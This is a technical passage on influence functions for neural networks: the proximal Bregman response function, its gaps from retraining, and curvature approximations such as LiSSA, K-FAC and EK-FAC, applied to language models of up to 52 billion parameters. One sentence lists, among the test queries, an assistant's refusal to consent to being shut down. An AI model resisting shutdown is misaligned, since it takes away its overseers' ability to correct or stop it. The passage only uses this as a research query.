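Multiplying this slope by 1/N gives the damped Gauss-Newton formula that researchers use in practice. Bae and colleagues derive the slope for linear models and show that, for deep networks, the formula exactly solves a linearized version of the objective. Choi and colleagues give the general derivation.

In this derivation, G is the exact Hessian of the divergence term at θˢ. The Gauss-Newton Hessian is therefore the correct matrix for the PBRF, whereas it was a convenient substitute when the goal was to estimate the effect of retraining. In the earlier example of a network with output θ², the training loss had a curvature of −0.5 at θ = 0.5. The proximal Bregman objective replaces the target with the network's present output, 0.25, so the divergence is ½(θ² − 0.25)². Its curvature at θ = 0.5 is 1, the Gauss-Newton value.

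The formula is exact only for an infinitesimal change in the weight of z, but removing z changes that weight by 1/N. Choi and colleagues note that for a change of this size, the derivation does not guarantee that the proximal Bregman objective has a unique minimum.

### The four numbers, stopped early

Suppose training θ on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 stops at 3 instead of reaching their mean of 4. Retraining without the 10 leads to θ = 2, a change of −1. This combines a change of +1 from finishing the training with a change of −2 from removing the 10. Using the total change to measure the effect of removing the 10 would therefore underestimate it by half.

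Without damping, the PBRF minimizes ½(θ − 3)² − ¼ × ½(θ − 10)², which puts θ at 0.67, a change of −2.33. The influence formula uses the slope at ε = 0 and gives a change of ¼ × (3 − 10) = −1.75, so the linearization error is 0.58. As in the earlier example, the formula does not account for the curvature lost by removing the 10.

The PBRF removes the effect of further training, but it does not give −2 either. The gradient of the loss on the 10 is −7 at θ = 3, compared with −6 at the fully trained θ = 4. The partly trained model fits the 10 worse, so removing the 10 moves θ further under the PBRF. The resulting θ of 0.67 is lower than any number in the dataset, so no completed retraining run on a subset of these numbers could produce it.

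With damping of 0.5, the PBRF moves by −1.40 and the influence estimate by −1.17. The table follows the whole sequence with this damping.

| Problem solved without the 10 | Resulting θ | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Cold-start retraining | 2 | – |
| Warm-start retraining | 2 | 0 (warm-start gap) |
| Warm-start retraining with the damping penalty | 2.4 | +0.4 (proximity gap) |
| PBRF | 1.6 | −0.8 (non-convergence gap) |
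| Influence estimate | 1.83 | +0.23 (linearization error) |

The solver error is zero because the inverse is exact. The absolute values of the five differences add up to 1.43, but the influence estimate is only 0.17 from the retrained value because the differences partly cancel. The sum of the absolute values is therefore an upper limit on the disagreement, and an estimate can match retraining closely because large differences happen to offset each other.

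### Measuring the five parts

Bae and colleagues trained each model on its full dataset and then deleted 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time. For each deletion, they solved every problem in the sequence. The warm-start runs lasted half as long as the original training and the cold-start runs one and a half times as long, so both had the same total amount of training when the original training is included. They measured each part of the disagreement as the average distance between the two models' outputs on the training data.

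The models included logistic regression on medical data, multilayer perceptrons (networks of fully connected layers) on regression and image tasks, and an eight-layer autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct its input. They also included four convolutional networks and a two-layer transformer language model trained on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text. The table shows five of the results.

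| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearization error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Perceptron, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
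| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

All five parts were negligible for logistic regression, as the classical theory predicts. In the deep networks, the gaps were usually far larger than the errors. The errors were least negligible in the transformer, the only language model in the study, where the linearization error was about a sixth of the proximity gap.

The small linearization errors are weaker evidence of accuracy than they look, because any method that predicts tiny changes will have small errors on this measure. Suppose the dataset had a million numbers with a mean of 4, including a 10, and training again stopped at 3. Removing the 10 would move the undamped PBRF by only about −0.000007, so a method that always predicted no change would almost match it. That method would still be off by about 1 from retraining, because completing the training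 would move θ from 3 to about 4. The correlations between predicted and actual changes are more informative than the errors.

Bae and colleagues reported these correlations for changes in test loss on a tenth of MNIST. The first three columns of numbers are Pearson correlations between the influence estimates and the results of each procedure.

| Network | Cold-start retraining | Warm-start retraining | PBRF | PBRF (Spearman) |
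|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The estimates were not consistently related to either form of retraining but agreed well with the PBRF. This agreement is much stronger evidence that they track the PBRF, because a method that predicted no change would not correlate with it. Results were similar on two regression datasets and FashionMNIST, where the estimates had Pearson correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 with the PBRF and −0.11 to 0.16 with cold-start retraining.

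Each correlation is imprecise because it is based on only 20 deletions. By the standard approximation, the 95% interval runs from about −0.80 to −0.14 for the perceptron's −0.55, and from about −0.37 to 0.51 for ResNet-20's 0.09. The −0.55 is also doubtful because another table in the same paper gives −0.10 for what appears to be the same comparison. Correlations with the PBRF that are close to 1 have much narrower intervals, but the interval for ResNet-20's 0.81 still extends down to 0.57.

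LeNet's Spearman correlation of 0.52 is a more serious exception. Its Pearson correlation of 0.93 may be high because of a few deletions with large effects, and the formula may order the remaining examples much less accurately. Someone using the scores to find the few most influential examples might not notice this, but someone who needed a full ranking would.

These retraining correlations are also much lower than the 0.86 that Koh and Liang found for a small convolutional network. One difference is that Koh and Liang tested the training images with the highest estimated influence, while Bae and colleagues deleted examples at random. Most random examples have small effects, which differences between training runs can easily hide. A low correlation with cold-start retraining therefore reflects both noise in the measured effects and the fact that influence functions estimate a different quantity.

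### Disagreements with the earlier tests

Bae and colleagues changed one setting at a time, using perceptrons on MNIST. Wider networks had a smaller linearization error, which fits other evidence that wide networks behave more like linear models. Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay reduced all five parts. More damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but increased the proximity gap, so the formula estimated the PBRF more accurately, but the PBRF was further from the result of retraining.

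They found no strong relationship between depth and any of the five parts, in networks of up to 15 layers. Basu and colleagues had found that the accuracy of influence estimates fell with depth, but they measured correlations with warm-start retraining for highly ranked examples rather than distances between outputs. The two studies also used different datasets and networks. Both results can be right, and neither settles how depth affects influence estimates in general.

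The two studies also disagree about whether warm and cold starts give similar results. Basu and colleagues found that they do, but in the later study the warm-start gap was often the largest of the five parts.

The size of that gap is surprising because Bae and colleagues gave the cold-start run the same initialization as the original model and, for the length of the original training, the same batch order. If deleting one example had changed training only slightly, the cold-start run would have passed close to θˢ and then ended near the warm-start run. The large gaps suggest that the two runs drifted apart, although remaining randomness in training may also have contributed.

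### Does the PBRF answer the user's question?

Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF can replace leave-one-out retraining as the standard for evaluating influence estimates. It is clearly defined even for a network with many minima and unfinished training. Researchers can also compute it directly by minimizing its objective, without retraining from scratch, and use the result to compare algorithms. If two methods for inverting the curvature matrix give different scores, the one that matches the PBRF more closely is better by this standard.

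The PBRF was constructed to match the formula. Its slope at ε = 0 is exactly the damped Gauss-Newton formula, so influence estimates can differ from it only because of linearization and solver error. A high correlation shows that these two errors are small, but not that the PBRF tells users what they want to know about their training data. For example, the PBRF is poorly suited to determining whether a language model would have acquired an ability without certain documents, because it holds the model close to its present predictions, which already reflect that ability.

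Bae and colleagues reply that the tasks for which people use influence functions usually do not need exact retraining results. To support this, they took a tenth of MNIST, gave random labels to 10% of the training examples, and ranked every example by its estimated effect on its own loss. Checking the top 20% of the PBRF's ranking would have found over 80% of the mislabelled examples. The influence estimates performed similarly, while checking in random order would find only about 20%.

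This is good evidence that the scores help with this task, but it does not show that the PBRF is the reason. Mislabelled examples tend to have high losses and large gradients, and an example's estimated effect on its own loss grows with the size of its gradient. Ranking the examples by loss alone might have worked nearly as well, but Bae and colleagues compared the rankings only with random inspection.

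A less prominent experiment in the same paper is more relevant to the objection. It continued training the perceptrons twice, once with the full data and once without the deleted example, and took the difference between the two models. This cancels much of the effect of training for longer while still using the original training objective. In the four-number example, this procedure would give exactly −2. The table shows how the influence estimates, computed here with the ordinary Hessian, correlated with the results of each procedure.

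| Dataset | Warm-start retraining | Difference between two runs | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| MNIST | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

The correlations with actual training were much higher once the effect of further training was subtracted. Influence estimates therefore help predict what happens when these models train without an example, and their agreement with the PBRF is not only a product of how the PBRF is defined. But both runs started from the existing model, so the experiment does not address the warm-start gap. It supports predictions about continued training but provides little evidence about a model trained from scratch.

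### How long the prediction lasts

In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) reached a related conclusion by examining five assumptions behind influence methods. They argued that four can be repaired or avoided, but not the assumption that a small change to the training data leads to a proportionally small change in the trained parameters.

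Convexity was one of the assumptions they could avoid. They proved that if the Hessian at the trained parameters is invertible, there is a unique nearby point where the reweighted loss has the same gradient as the original loss has at the trained parameters. The undamped influence formula is the first-order estimate of this point, whether or not training had converged. In the four-number example where training stopped at θ = 3, the gradient is −1 and the matching point without the 10 is θ = 0.67, the same as the undamped PBRF. The matching point and the undamped PBRF always coincide when a model's outputs are linear in its parameters. In a deep network they can differ, because the matching point involves the true Hessian and the PBRF involves the Gauss-Newton Hessian.

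The existence of this nearby point does not mean that retraining will reach it. Schioppa and colleagues compared two training runs that start from the same parameters but give slightly different weights to the data. They proved that the distance between the runs is at most

C ε S (1 + exp(2AS))

where S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, ε is the size of the reweighting, and A and C are constants that depend on the loss. A small difference early in training changes the gradients at later steps, which can enlarge the difference further. The limit grows exponentially with S, so the reweighting may have to be extremely small for a linear approximation to hold until the end of a long run.

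This is only an upper limit, so they also measured the distance. They fine-tuned the language model BERT to classify the sentiment of sentences, and trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10. Starting from a partly trained model, they increased the weight of 16 training examples and continued training. In both networks, the distance from the unmodified run grew exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly. The modified and unmodified runs used the same batch order and random numbers, so random differences between them cannot explain this growth.

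They then tested how long influence scores predicted changes in loss. They lowered the weights of 32 training examples one at a time, continued training, and compared the predictions for 16 test examples with the measured changes after each step. They repeated this nine times with different examples. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fell and fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation was never as high and declined steadily.

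The test changed training more than removing an example would. Each step subtracted a hundredth of the example's loss from the batch loss. If the batch loss is an average, this is about 500 times what removing one of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would subtract on average. The effect of a smaller change might have stayed predictable for longer, but because the growth is exponential, even a much smaller change would add comparatively few steps.

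Schioppa and colleagues concluded that influence functions can predict the effects of only a limited number of fine-tuning steps, and that researchers should stop evaluating them against retraining from scratch. The PBRF limits the prediction by distance from the current model instead of by training time, but the two limits are related because, as in the earlier tests with brief retraining, stopping early restricts movement in flat directions much as damping does. This comparison assumes fixed curvature, so it does not account for the divergence that Schioppa and colleagues measured.

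They also proposed a use for influence scores that requires them to predict only short-term changes. To correct a model's error on a test example, they found the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong answer, changed their labels to the correct one, and fine-tuned on them for up to 50 steps. For BERT, this corrected far more errors than doing the same with random examples that shared the wrong label. For the ResNet, it raised the success rate by only 2% on average and reduced the number of steps by 6%. The benefit was greater in the network where influence scores had predicted short-term changes better, which supports their explanation, although two networks are too few to establish the pattern.

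### Later uses and disputes

Researchers have since used the PBRF mainly as a reference for testing computations, as Grosse and colleagues did in their check on a language model with 810 million parameters. Choi and colleagues list studies that used it to evaluate language-model influence estimates, methods for inverting the curvature matrix, and approximations to changes in a network's outputs. Another study extended it to removing connections from graphs. In all these cases, a good result means that the algorithm accurately computes the intended quantity.

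Some applications need only the PBRF. In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) used influence scores to steer a language model, which means changing its internal activations while it runs so that its output expresses a chosen concept. They gave more weight to example texts with high scores for the concept. They interpret a high score to mean that training more on the text would strengthen the concept while changing little else about the model's behaviour. This interpretation is close to the definition of the PBRF and does not refer to retraining. The method outperformed existing steering methods of the same type at reducing toxic output, introducing chosen objects and increasing truthfulness.

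*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the PBRF a larger role, describing it as a way to formulate influence functions without unrealistic assumptions. The PBRF removes the need to assume a unique optimum and completed training by changing what the formula estimates. Someone who wants to predict the result of retraining still has to assume that the three gaps are small.

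*Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (2026) cites the PBRF but finds no universal consensus on what influence functions mean in neural networks. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that the standard repairs move the target away from leave-one-out retraining, which is itself sensitive to randomness in training and can miss the joint effect of a group of examples. They instead tested whether the highest-scoring examples contain the grammatical pattern or fact that a model had learned from a known part of its training data. Mlodozeniec and colleagues define the target as a change in the distribution of models that training could produce.

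Researchers who want to predict retraining treat the gaps as errors to reduce. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* identifies the warm-start and non-convergence gaps as two large sources of error in influence functions, and suggests that averaging over several trained models can help with the warm-start gap. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, which has the same lead author as the PBRF paper, points out that an influence function computed from the final parameters cannot account for the optimizer or for when the model saw an example. If a model was trained on one dataset and then on another, the formula treats the two as a single dataset and assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both. The PBRF does not need that assumption, but it also starts from the final model and does not account for the order of training.

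## Computing the estimates for language models and checking the computation

For a model with 52 billion parameters, the matrix in the damped Gauss-Newton formula has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so no computer can store or invert it. Influence estimates for language models therefore use an approximate inverse-Hessian-vector product. This approximation adds solver error to the differences between the PBRF and retraining.

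### LiSSA

A computer can multiply G by a vector without ever writing G down, at roughly the cost of computing a gradient. LiSSA, the algorithm that Koh and Liang brought to influence functions, uses only such products. To find (G + λI)⁻¹v for a gradient v, it starts from r₀ = v and repeats

rⱼ = v + (I − α(G̃ + λI)) rⱼ₋₁

Here G̃ is an estimate of G from a small batch of data, and α is a step size small enough that the sequence doesn't diverge. After many steps, α rⱼ settles near the answer. With one parameter, a damped curvature of 0.5, α = 1 and v = 1, the sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, … approaches 1/0.5 = 2.

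The sequence converges slowly in directions of low curvature. The largest curvature limits α, so if the largest curvature is 1, α can be at most about 1. In a direction with a damped curvature of 0.001, the algorithm then covers only 63% of the distance to the limit in 1,000 steps and needs about 3,000 to cover 95%. Grosse and colleagues note that accurate results often take thousands of steps, that each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and that the process has to be repeated for every new query. Before their study, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with 300 million parameters.

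### K-FAC and EK-FAC

K-FAC, or Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, replaces G with a simpler matrix that a computer can invert exactly. James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced it in 2015 to speed up training.

Its first simplification is to ignore curvature between layers. G then becomes a set of blocks, one per layer, and inverting it means inverting each block. This assumes that changing one layer's weights does not alter how the loss responds to a change in another's.

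Each block is still too large, so K-FAC also simplifies within the layer. Suppose a layer takes M inputs, collected in a vector a, and produces P outputs by multiplying a by its weight matrix W. Backpropagation gives a vector d, the gradient of the loss with respect to those outputs. The gradient for the weight from input i to output k is then just aᵢ times dₖ. For the whole layer, this is the Kronecker product a ⊗ d, which multiplies every entry of a by every entry of d. The layer's block of G is the average over the data of

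(a ⊗ d)(a ⊗ d)ᵀ = aaᵀ ⊗ ddᵀ

K-FAC treats a and d as statistically independent, so that the average of the product becomes the product of two averages:

G for the layer ≈ A ⊗ S, where A = average of aaᵀ and S = average of ddᵀ

A has M rows and S has P rows. The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so only the small matrices A and S need to be inverted. These averages describe G only if the gradients d are computed with labels sampled from the model's own predictions. Using the true next word in the text instead would give a different matrix with less favourable properties.

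K-FAC's assumption that inputs and output gradients are independent can be badly wrong. For example, a single weight might have an input a and an output gradient d that are both 1 on a tenth of the examples and both 0 on the rest. The true curvature is the average of a²d², which is 0.1. K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of d² and gets 0.01, so its inverse curvature is ten times too large.

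EK-FAC, which Thomas George and colleagues proposed in 2018, corrects errors of this kind. It first finds the eigenvectors of A and S, whose Kronecker products are the eigenvectors of A ⊗ S. K-FAC estimates the curvature along each eigenvector of A ⊗ S as an eigenvalue of A times an eigenvalue of S. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors but replaces each of these estimates with the average squared gradient along the same eigenvector, which it measures in a second pass over the data. In the one-weight example, this gives 0.1, the correct value.

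Damping then only means adding λ to these eigenvalues. To apply the inverse to a query's gradient, one arranges the gradient as a matrix with the shape of W, rotates it into the eigenvectors' coordinates, divides each entry by its damped eigenvalue and rotates the result back. The eigenvectors and eigenvalues are the same for every query, so each new query needs only a few matrix multiplications.

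For example, a network of ten layers, each with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, has 40 million weights if we leave out biases.

| Curvature matrix | Numbers to store |
|---|---|
| Full Gauss-Newton Hessian | 1.6 quadrillion |
| One exact block per layer | 160 trillion |
| K-FAC | 170 million |
| EK-FAC | 210 million |

For each layer, EK-FAC stores 1 million numbers for the eigenvectors of A, 16 million for the eigenvectors of S, and 4 million eigenvalues. The total is about five times the size of the network, which is burdensome but feasible for a large model.

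EK-FAC still ignores curvature between layers. It also corrects the scale of the curvature along K-FAC's eigenvectors without changing their directions, so if the true eigenvectors of a layer's curvature are not Kronecker products, it misses interactions between the directions it uses. Even so, *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) describes EK-FAC as the de facto standard when researchers use K-FAC for influence functions.

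### From 810 million to 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to four transformer language models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. A transformer layer contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens (words or pieces of words), and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Grosse and colleagues computed influence only through the MLP weights, treating the other weights as fixed. The MLPs hold most of the parameters, and earlier research had located factual knowledge in them, but they expected this approach to miss some influence that passes through attention.

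A transformer applies the same weights to every token, so the gradient for a 512-token sequence is a sum of 512 products a ⊗ d rather than one. The curvature is 512 times that of one token if the tokens' contributions are independent, and 512² times if they are identical. For real text, the factor is somewhere in between and probably differs by direction, since a document's topic persists while grammatical roles change from word to word. Grosse and colleagues fitted A and S as if tokens were independent, then measured the eigenvalues using the full summed gradients. This gives unbiased estimates of the curvature along each of EK-FAC's directions, whatever the correlation between tokens. For the largest models, they saved memory by dividing each layer's block into smaller ones.

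"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" sets the damping term λ in each layer to a tenth of the mean eigenvalue. In units of the mean, the inverse then multiplies a direction of average curvature by 1/1.1 and a flat one by 1/0.1, so no direction is weighted more than 11 times as heavily as an average one. If a few large eigenvalues dominate the mean, as the spectra of smaller networks suggest, most eigenvalues lie well below a tenth of it and their directions get almost the same multiplier. The inverse then mainly shrinks the few directions of high curvature and leaves the rest of the gradient nearly unchanged, apart from a common scale factor.

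Once the inverse-Hessian-vector product can be computed efficiently, the training gradients take the most compute. Calculating one for every sequence in the pretraining data would take as much compute as pretraining the model, and a naive method would repeat this for every query. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to avoid this.

The first was TF-IDF filtering, a standard search technique that scores documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The researchers computed influence only for the 10,000 highest-scoring sequences. This filter takes little compute, but it excludes texts related to the query only in meaning, so it can miss the abstract connections the researchers wanted to find.

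The second, query batching, computes each training gradient once, compares it with many queries and then discards it. This works because a training gradient does not depend on the query. All the query gradients must fit in memory, so Grosse and colleagues compressed each one to a matrix of rank 32, which is a sum of 32 products of two vectors. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, that takes 160,000 numbers instead of 4 million. On the 52-billion-parameter model, scores computed with the compressed gradients correlated closely with those computed without compression.

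Sindlinger and colleagues found weaker agreement between rank-32 batching and random projection, another form of compression, on a much smaller model. The Spearman correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.75 and the Pearson correlations from 0.55 to 0.85. They used only 16 pairs of queries for each grammatical pattern, and each score was the difference between two nearly identical sentences, which makes small compression errors matter more. Neither method was a ground truth, so the disagreement does not show which one was inaccurate, but it is a reason to check the compression again on each new model and kind of query.

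With query batching, Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million sequences, or about 5 billion tokens. They had estimated that, for most queries, about 5 million unfiltered sequences would contain as many highly influential texts as the TF-IDF search found. The scan covered only a fraction of the pretraining data, so the rest probably contains more influential sequences.

Because EK-FAC treats layers separately, each score is a sum of contributions from the layers, and one can divide it further among the tokens of the training sequence. A high score for a token does not mean that deleting it would have a large effect, because the gradient at one token depends on the words before it and on the predictions after it.

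The study used pretrained models, although many of the queries came from conversations with a larger, fine-tuned assistant. The scores therefore concern how a model became able to produce a response during pretraining, and do not cover the effects of fine-tuning.

### The check against the PBRF

Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC by comparing its estimates with the PBRF. They included LiSSA and a much simpler method, gradient similarity, as baselines. Gradient similarity leaves out the curvature and scores a training example by the dot product of its gradient with the query's. The rationale is that a single small step of gradient descent on the example changes the query's loss in proportion to that dot product.

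Accounting for curvature can reverse the ranking of training examples. Suppose the curvature is 100 along one direction and 1 along another, and the query's gradient is (1, 1). A training example with gradient (10, 0) has a dot product of 10 with the query's gradient, and one with gradient (0, 1) has a dot product of 1. Dividing each component by the curvature in its direction changes the scores to 0.1 and 1. The first example has a larger gradient, but it moves the parameters less because the loss on the rest of the data rises steeply in that direction.

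On small models, Grosse and colleagues could minimize the PBRF's objective until it converged. They trained perceptrons with two hidden layers on MNIST, FashionMNIST and several regression datasets, and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. For each test example, they estimated the influence of 500 random training examples and computed the Pearson correlation between these estimates and the PBRF, then averaged the correlations over ten test examples and seeds. EK-FAC performed about as well as LiSSA on every dataset, and both had higher correlations than gradient similarity. EK-FAC was also orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA over several queries, even counting the time to fit it.

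They then repeated the test on the 810-million-parameter language model with five queries, including an assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down and questions about inflation and the Canadian prime minister. Averaged over the five, the ordering was the same. The sequences that EK-FAC ranked highest clearly shared words with the query, while those that gradient similarity ranked highest had no noticeable relationship to it. The gradient similarity baseline used raw dot products, however, so a few sequences with very large gradients may have dominated its rankings.

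The result shows that replacing LiSSA, a slow iterative solver, with EK-FAC loses little accuracy, at least on average and up to 810 million parameters. The rest of the study needed this replacement because LiSSA would have required far too much computation. At this size, the PBRF values used as the reference were also approximate, because Grosse and colleagues estimated them with many optimization steps and could not be confident that the solution was accurate. Some of the remaining disagreement may therefore come from errors in the reference.

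The main findings concern the few highest-scoring sequences among millions, and the check probably included none of them. A random sample of 500 contains, on average, 0.05 sequences from the top 0.01%, so the correlation mostly reflects how well the method scores ordinary sequences. A Pearson correlation also does not test whether the scores are the right size, which matters for any claim about how much a single sequence contributed.

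Grosse and colleagues reported no comparison with the PBRF for the three larger models, although the kinds of text that scored highest changed markedly with model size. They considered retraining prohibitively expensive and reported no comparison with it at any model size, so the three gaps between the PBRF and retraining remain unknown for these models.

### Does better curvature predict retraining better?

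If the gaps are large, a more accurate inverse won't necessarily bring the estimates closer to the effect of retraining. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, tested this on networks small enough that the exact Hessian could be inverted. They trained perceptrons on 1,617 small images of handwritten digits, then started from K-FAC and removed one approximation at a time until they reached the exact Hessian. For each setting, they trained about 5,000 models, with 50 seeds for each of 100 random halves of the data.

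More accurate curvature generally gave a higher linear datamodeling score. The exact Hessian scored highest, narrowly ahead of the Gauss-Newton Hessian, followed by separate exact blocks, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The differences shrank as training approached convergence. Scores also fell with depth for every method, consistent with Basu and colleagues but not with the later studies that found no clear effect of depth.

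The table covers the four approximations that lead from the exact Hessian to K-FAC, for a network with eight layers. "Error" is each approximation's share of the total error in the inverse, and "score" is its share of the total fall in the linear datamodeling score.

| Approximation | Error, 10 epochs | Score, 10 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | Score, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4% | 72% | 0% | 5% |
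| Gauss-Newton to separate blocks | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| Separate blocks to EK-FAC | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

The first row matters most for the PBRF, for which the Gauss-Newton Hessian is the exact matrix. After ten epochs, switching from the ordinary Hessian to Gauss-Newton caused most of the fall in the score. In a partly trained network, a change that makes an estimate more accurate for the PBRF can therefore make it less accurate for retraining. By 1,000 epochs the effect had nearly vanished. Large language models are also not trained to convergence, but this experiment doesn't show which column they resemble.

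Ignoring curvature between layers did the most damage late in training, though it contributed little to the error in the inverse. Grosse and colleagues' estimates make this approximation. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* offers a way to avoid it by using EK-FAC to speed up an iterative solver similar to LiSSA. EK-FAC evens out the curvature so that flat directions no longer slow the solver, which then needs only a few hundred steps. Since each step multiplies by the actual Gauss-Newton Hessian, the solver can recover what EK-FAC leaves out. Hong and colleagues cite this method as improving attribution over EK-FAC alone on several architectures.

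Their own evidence comes from tiny networks. They discarded eigenvalues below a threshold and inverted the rest, instead of using damping. An error in K-FAC's estimate of a small eigenvalue then causes a large error in the inverse, much of which damping would hide.

This may be why refitting the eigenvalues made less difference for Sindlinger and colleagues, who used damping on a GPT-2-type language model. The scores from K-FAC and EK-FAC had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.97. At the better damping setting, an average of 56.1% of EK-FAC's ten highest-scoring sentences contained the grammatical pattern in question, against 55.9% for K-FAC. They concluded that refitting was not worth the extra pass over the data. However, finding such sentences is less demanding than predicting the outcome of retraining.

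They also compared K-FAC with gradient similarity and TrackStar, a method designed for large training sets. TrackStar first compresses every gradient by random projection, which multiplies it by a random matrix to give a much shorter vector while roughly preserving dot products. It replaces the Hessian with the average of ggᵀ over the compressed gradients g of both the training examples and the queries. Including the queries gives less weight to features they all share, such as their format. TrackStar then applies the inverse square root of this matrix to both gradients and scales each to length 1, so the score is a cosine similarity. The scaling stops texts with huge gradients from dominating, but the score no longer predicts how much the loss would change.

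Of the three methods, K-FAC did best and gradient similarity did worst on all four grammatical patterns, even though all three scaled gradients to length 1 here. But Sindlinger and colleagues note that gradient similarity, which ignores curvature, often performed as well as EK-FAC when Jaburi and colleagues traced harmful behaviour to training data in fine-tuning experiments in 2025. With heavy damping, EK-FAC changes most of the gradient only slightly, so the two methods may give similar rankings for some queries.

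Methods can also succeed equally often at a task while ranking the training data differently. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods directly on five tasks and seven fine-tuned language models in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. Four of the methods, including an influence function, used gradients. The others used the model's internal activations, separate text-embedding models or shared words. Rankings from methods of the same type, such as two that use gradients, agreed only moderately. Agreement between types was low and depended on the task, though it was stable across models.

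Schoenegger and Roth suggest that methods perform similarly in applications because they agree on which of two examples matters more, even when they disagree on the full ranking. Two rankings with a Kendall correlation of τ order a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs the same way, so even a correlation of 0.3 means agreement on 65% of pairs. The low correlations matter more to anyone reading a list of top-ranked texts, because another reasonable method might have produced a different list. Agreement would not prove either list right, since two methods can share an error.

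Retraining compares the methods more directly. In work on *Bergson*, an open-source library for data attribution, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText and retrained it 400 times to measure how well each method predicted the effect on 50 test texts. EK-FAC had a linear datamodeling score of 0.257 and TrackStar 0.184, each with a margin of about 0.015. TrackStar may have scored lower because it used compressed gradients, while EK-FAC used full ones.

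Noise in retraining cannot explain these low scores, because a method that differentiates through the whole fine-tuning run scored 0.983 on the same models. The low scores come from the estimates, which approximate the curvature and use only the final model, but this comparison does not separate the effects of these two simplifications.

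## Randomness between training runs and methods that trace the whole run

Training the same network twice on the same data usually produces two different models, because each run starts from different random parameters and processes the data in a different order. The effect of removing a training example therefore varies from run to run. An attribution method could predict the average effect over many runs, the change in the whole distribution of trained models, or the change in one particular run. Methods that follow a single run step by step can predict that run very accurately, which helps show where influence functions go wrong.

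### When the seed matters more than the example

In the following invented example, a researcher trains a network four times with a training example and four times without it. The table gives the loss on one test image for each run. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices.

| Seed | Loss with the example | Loss without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.58 | +0.16 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.09 |
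| 3 | 0.61 | 0.51 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.61 | +0.11 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.54 | +0.02 |

Removing the example raises the average loss by 0.02, but the loss varies far more than that between seeds, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. The example would look very helpful from seed 1 alone and harmful from seed 3 alone. It would take about a hundred runs with the example and a hundred without it before a change of 0.02 exceeded twice its standard error. An influence estimate of +0.02 would therefore match the average but none of the individual rows in the table.

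Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how often real effects stand out from this variation. They used tiny training sets, with 150 MNIST images of three digits and 500 CIFAR-10 images, so that they could remove each image in turn. For each removal, they compared ten runs on the full data with ten runs without the image, using the last five checkpoints (saved copies of the parameters) from each run. They then calculated a p-value for every pair of training and test images. The p-value is low when removing the training image changes the loss on the test image by a large amount compared with the variation between models. The table shows the average p-values for a small convolutional network.

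| Data | What differed between runs | Leave-one-out retraining | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three digits | Initialization | 0.331 | 0.352 |
| MNIST, three digits | Data order | 0.025 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Initialization | 0.692 | 0.575 |
| CIFAR-10 | Data order | 0.487 | 0.484 |

On the digits, most training images had a consistent effect when the runs shared an initialization, but not when the initialization varied. On CIFAR-10, noise dominated in both cases. If removing an image never had an effect, the p-values from a well-calibrated test would average about 0.5. One of these averages is well above that, and checkpoints from the same run are not independent, so the p-values are more useful for comparing settings than as exact probabilities.

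The effects were also less consistent in more complex models. On the digits, when only the data order varied, the average p-value for retraining rose from 0.025 for a two-layer network to 0.370 for a three-layer one. It was 0.786 for a vision transformer, although Nguyen and colleagues trained only about as many of its parameters as the three-layer network had.

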